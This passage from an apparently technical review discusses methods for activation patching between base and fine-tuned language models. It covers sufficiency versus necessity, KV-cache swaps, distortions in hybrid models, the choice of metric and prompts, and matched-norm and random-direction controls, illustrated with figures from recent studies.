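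Todd and colleagues tested this by copying the fine-tuned activations into the base model, but only along the 14 dimensions that hold the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add. Accuracy rose to 37.3%, which closes about 3% of the gap. A random set of dimensions did no better. However, copying activations along the 16 directions where the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Ranking changes by size therefore worked much better here than choosing the one that was easiest to interpret. One weakness is that the 14-dimension patch left out the circles for the sum of the two numbers, which had also become sharper.

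The result also doesn't mean that the circles are irrelevant. Todd and colleagues trained another version only to improve the circles, not on the answers, and it reached 73.3%. This training evidently made other changes too, which the base model needed to answer correctly.

Layer-level results give less support to premise 5. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched one layer at a time from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, using 80 pairs of better and worse answers, and then tried to predict the effect of patching from the size of each layer's activation difference. Only layer 8 had any predictive value, and its coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference there went with a smaller effect. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small model and the regression method sets most coefficients to zero by design.

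Li and colleagues, who found only a weak link between attention changes and importance, also found that the residual stream changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers for every model and task they tried. Because this peak appears in the same place for sentiment, translation and question answering, it is weak evidence of what a model learned from any one of these fine-tunes.

Repeating the fine-tune and finding the same activation differences doesn't show that those differences cause the change in behavior. In a worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), the largest divergence appeared at layer 22, and the pattern across layers was almost identical for three training seeds (a correlation of 0.99). The paper still describes this evidence as correlational, which is right because side effects of training can be reproducible too.

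The size of an activation change matched its effect more closely when Laubrock (2026) compared positions in the prompt in *Represented but misread*. Laubrock asked models, before and after SFT, whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. SFT barely changed the activations at the text, with similarity scores of 0.97 to 0.999 in three models, but changed those at the answer position far more. In the two models used for patching, copying the text's activations at the middle layer had no effect, while copying those after the text transferred most or all of the change in judgement.

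Even so, small changes sometimes mattered. In Apertus, one of the two models, the text's activations accounted for 22–46% of the change when Laubrock patched them into the base model at layers 2 to 12. By the middle layer, later tokens had already attended to the text, so a patch there could no longer affect them.

### Sufficient, necessary, both or neither

Patching a component's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, or removing the component from the fine-tuned model, tests whether it is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two can differ widely and that, without further assumptions, neither bounds the other.

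Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 1 logit in the base model, and fine-tuning makes two heads each lower that lead by 2. Patching either head into the base model flips the answer, so each is sufficient. Removing either head from the fine-tuned model still leaves "no" ahead by 1, so neither is necessary. Heads can also be necessary but not sufficient. If a neuron responds only to inputs above 1 and two heads each supply 0.8, it activates only when both contribute.

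*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested patching in both directions on 12 fine-tuned behaviours in three models. When a model generates text, its attention heads read the KV cache, which stores key and value vectors for the earlier tokens. Swapping this cache between the original and fine-tuned models separates changes in how they process earlier text from changes in how they produce each new token.

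| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Its cache is enough to change the base model | Answering in German, refusing, writing in lowercase, misaligned answers | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Its cache is not enough | Misaligned answers in Qwen, if the patch leaves out the last prompt token | Extracting data, parsing sentences, transcribing pronunciation |

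For most behaviours, patching in either direction led to the same conclusion. Habits and dispositions depended mainly on the cache, while new abilities depended mainly on the fine-tuned weights during generation. For example, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and its base model never did. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for all tokens, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, closing two thirds of the gap. Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning made the models rely less on their caches.

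Even a large effect can depend on which model the activations come from. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, combined the early layers of one model with the late layers of another and measured how far the logit of the fine-tuned model's preferred token exceeded that of the base model's. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching to the tuned late layers increased this difference by an average of 2.44 logits when the early layers were also tuned, but only 0.76 when they came from the base model. Someone who tested only with tuned early layers would greatly overestimate what the late layers had learned by themselves.

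In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, by contrast, the late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed their own model's early layers. This large effect therefore hardly depended on the changes to the early layers.

The size of the weight update doesn't determine how much the late layers depend on the early ones either. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to give the same answers in response to either ordinary instructions or invented codes. The updates had almost the same norm in every run (9.19 to 9.71), but the late layers' effect depended on the tuned early layers by 5.56 logits more with the codes than with the instructions.

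### Activations that don't fit the receiving model

A patched model is a hybrid that nobody trained, so its behaviour may have little to do with either original. Laubrock measured how well each model distinguished human from AI text using d′, a score that is 0 at chance and negative if the judgements tend to be reversed. Apertus scored 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after. Patching the SFT model's activations at the positions after the text into the base model lowered its score to −0.42, a drop equal to 181% of the gap between the two models. The reverse patch raised the SFT model's score to 0.41, closing 96% of the gap. Another hybrid, in which only the first layer came from the SFT model, scored 0.73, better than either original.

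Similar hybrids stayed close to the range of their original models when judging whether statements were true. But the models were already good at that task, and Laubrock points out that judgements near chance are easier to disturb. Loos and Eberle saw a more obvious failure when they took models trained to parse sentences and replaced the cache for all tokens with the base model's. Between 17% and 41% of the answers became incoherent loops, so a drop in accuracy in this test doesn't show that the fine-tuned cache held the ability.

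Differences in scale can also distort a patch. In the earlier example, a block's output of length 20 turns a stream of length 100 by 11.3 degrees. If fine-tuning has only made the stream and every block output 10% longer, the same block's output has length 22 in the fine-tuned model. Patched into the base model's stream, it turns the stream by 12.4 degrees, compared with 11.3 degrees in either model without the patch. Dividing the copied activation by the fitted factor c, here 1.1, removes the error. Prakash and colleagues note that their fine-tuned heads could have used different norms, but Llama-7B could evidently use their outputs.

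It therefore helps to check how unusual a patched activation is. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, replaces neuron activations with averages because setting them to zero can push the stream into states that don't normally occur in the model. On average, the patched activations kept more than 99.5% of their original length. This check rules out gross distortions but can miss subtle ones.

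Other components can compensate for a patched one, a problem the same study also addresses. If a second neuron takes over when the first is silenced, both may look unimportant, so the researchers repeat the search after each round to find these backups.

A patch can also have no effect because no later layer uses the patched activation. According to *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), the last 18 of the 42 layers in Gemma-4-E4B reuse keys and values from earlier layers. From layer 23 onwards, patching any token except the last one therefore cannot affect the output, however important the information at that token is.

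### The measure and the prompts

The same patch can recover very different shares of the gap depending on how the gap is measured. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the correct one trails by 6 logits in the base model and leads by 6 after fine-tuning.

| Lead of the correct answer after patching | Share of the gap in logits | In probability | In accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
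| +1 | 58% | 73% | 100% |

Measured by accuracy, a component that accounts for a quarter of the effect would look useless, and one that accounts for slightly over half would look like a complete explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends logit differences over raw probabilities for this reason. It also warns against dividing by a small gap. Prakash and colleagues studied a third fine-tuned model, Vicuna, which scored 67% against Llama-7B's 66%. On 500 questions, that gap is about five answers, so a patch that happened to fix five more would appear to recover 100% of it.

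Choosing prompts by their outcome creates another bias. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that patching a single activation at layer 26 recovered 78% of the gain from training a model to resist suggested wrong answers. The experiment used only prompts where the base model was wrong and the trained model was right, so the base model's accuracy started at 0% and any disturbance that changed answers could only raise it. A random disturbance of the same size would show how much of the 78% arises this way.

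Patching results may not carry over to other prompts either. In Laubrock's study, the first eight SFT layers of Apertus were enough to remove the base model's ability to judge textbook summaries. On short chat messages, those eight layers did not reproduce the effect of SFT, which took 16 layers.

### Controls for patching

The simplest control replaces an activation with itself. The output should stay exactly the same, as it did in Zhou's experiments, and any change would indicate a bug.

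A random-direction control adds a random vector instead of the real difference. Researchers usually scale the vector to the same length as the real difference, so it is also a matched-norm control. The study of help-seeking uses both controls. If the random vector closes as much of the gap as the real difference does, the patch worked by disturbing the model, not by transferring anything learned.

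Random vectors are a weak control, though, because later layers may hardly respond to them. Differences taken from real activations or from a control fine-tune are a stricter control. For single neurons, the vision-language study patches 300 control neurons, drawn from the same layers as the candidates in similar proportions, and requires a safety neuron's effect to stand out from theirs.

Chen and colleagues' control matched the number of neurons in each layer but not the size of the change. They chose the safety neurons because those changed most, so the random neurons must have changed less. Suppose the 20,000 safety neurons changed by 0.5 each and the random ones by 0.05. Patching the safety neurons then moves the activations a distance of about 71 (0.5 × √20,000), and patching the random ones moves them about 7. The random patch may have failed partly because it was smaller. Scaling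 up the random changes to match, tenfold in this example, would separate the effect of which neurons are patched from the effect of how far the activations move.

Matching norms also shows how much of a component's effect comes from the size of its activation change. If effects grew in proportion to the norm, shrinking head A's change from 40 units to 3 would reduce its share of the gap from 2% to 0.15%. Head B, which accounts for 60% of the gap, would then have 400 times as much effect per unit as head A.

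But effects don't always grow in proportion to length. The component that flipped the answer in the first section would do nothing at half its length, because the neuron would receive 0.96, below its threshold of 1. A matched-norm comparison at a single length can miss a direction that matters, so it is worth repeating at several lengths, including the length the difference has in the fine-tuned model.
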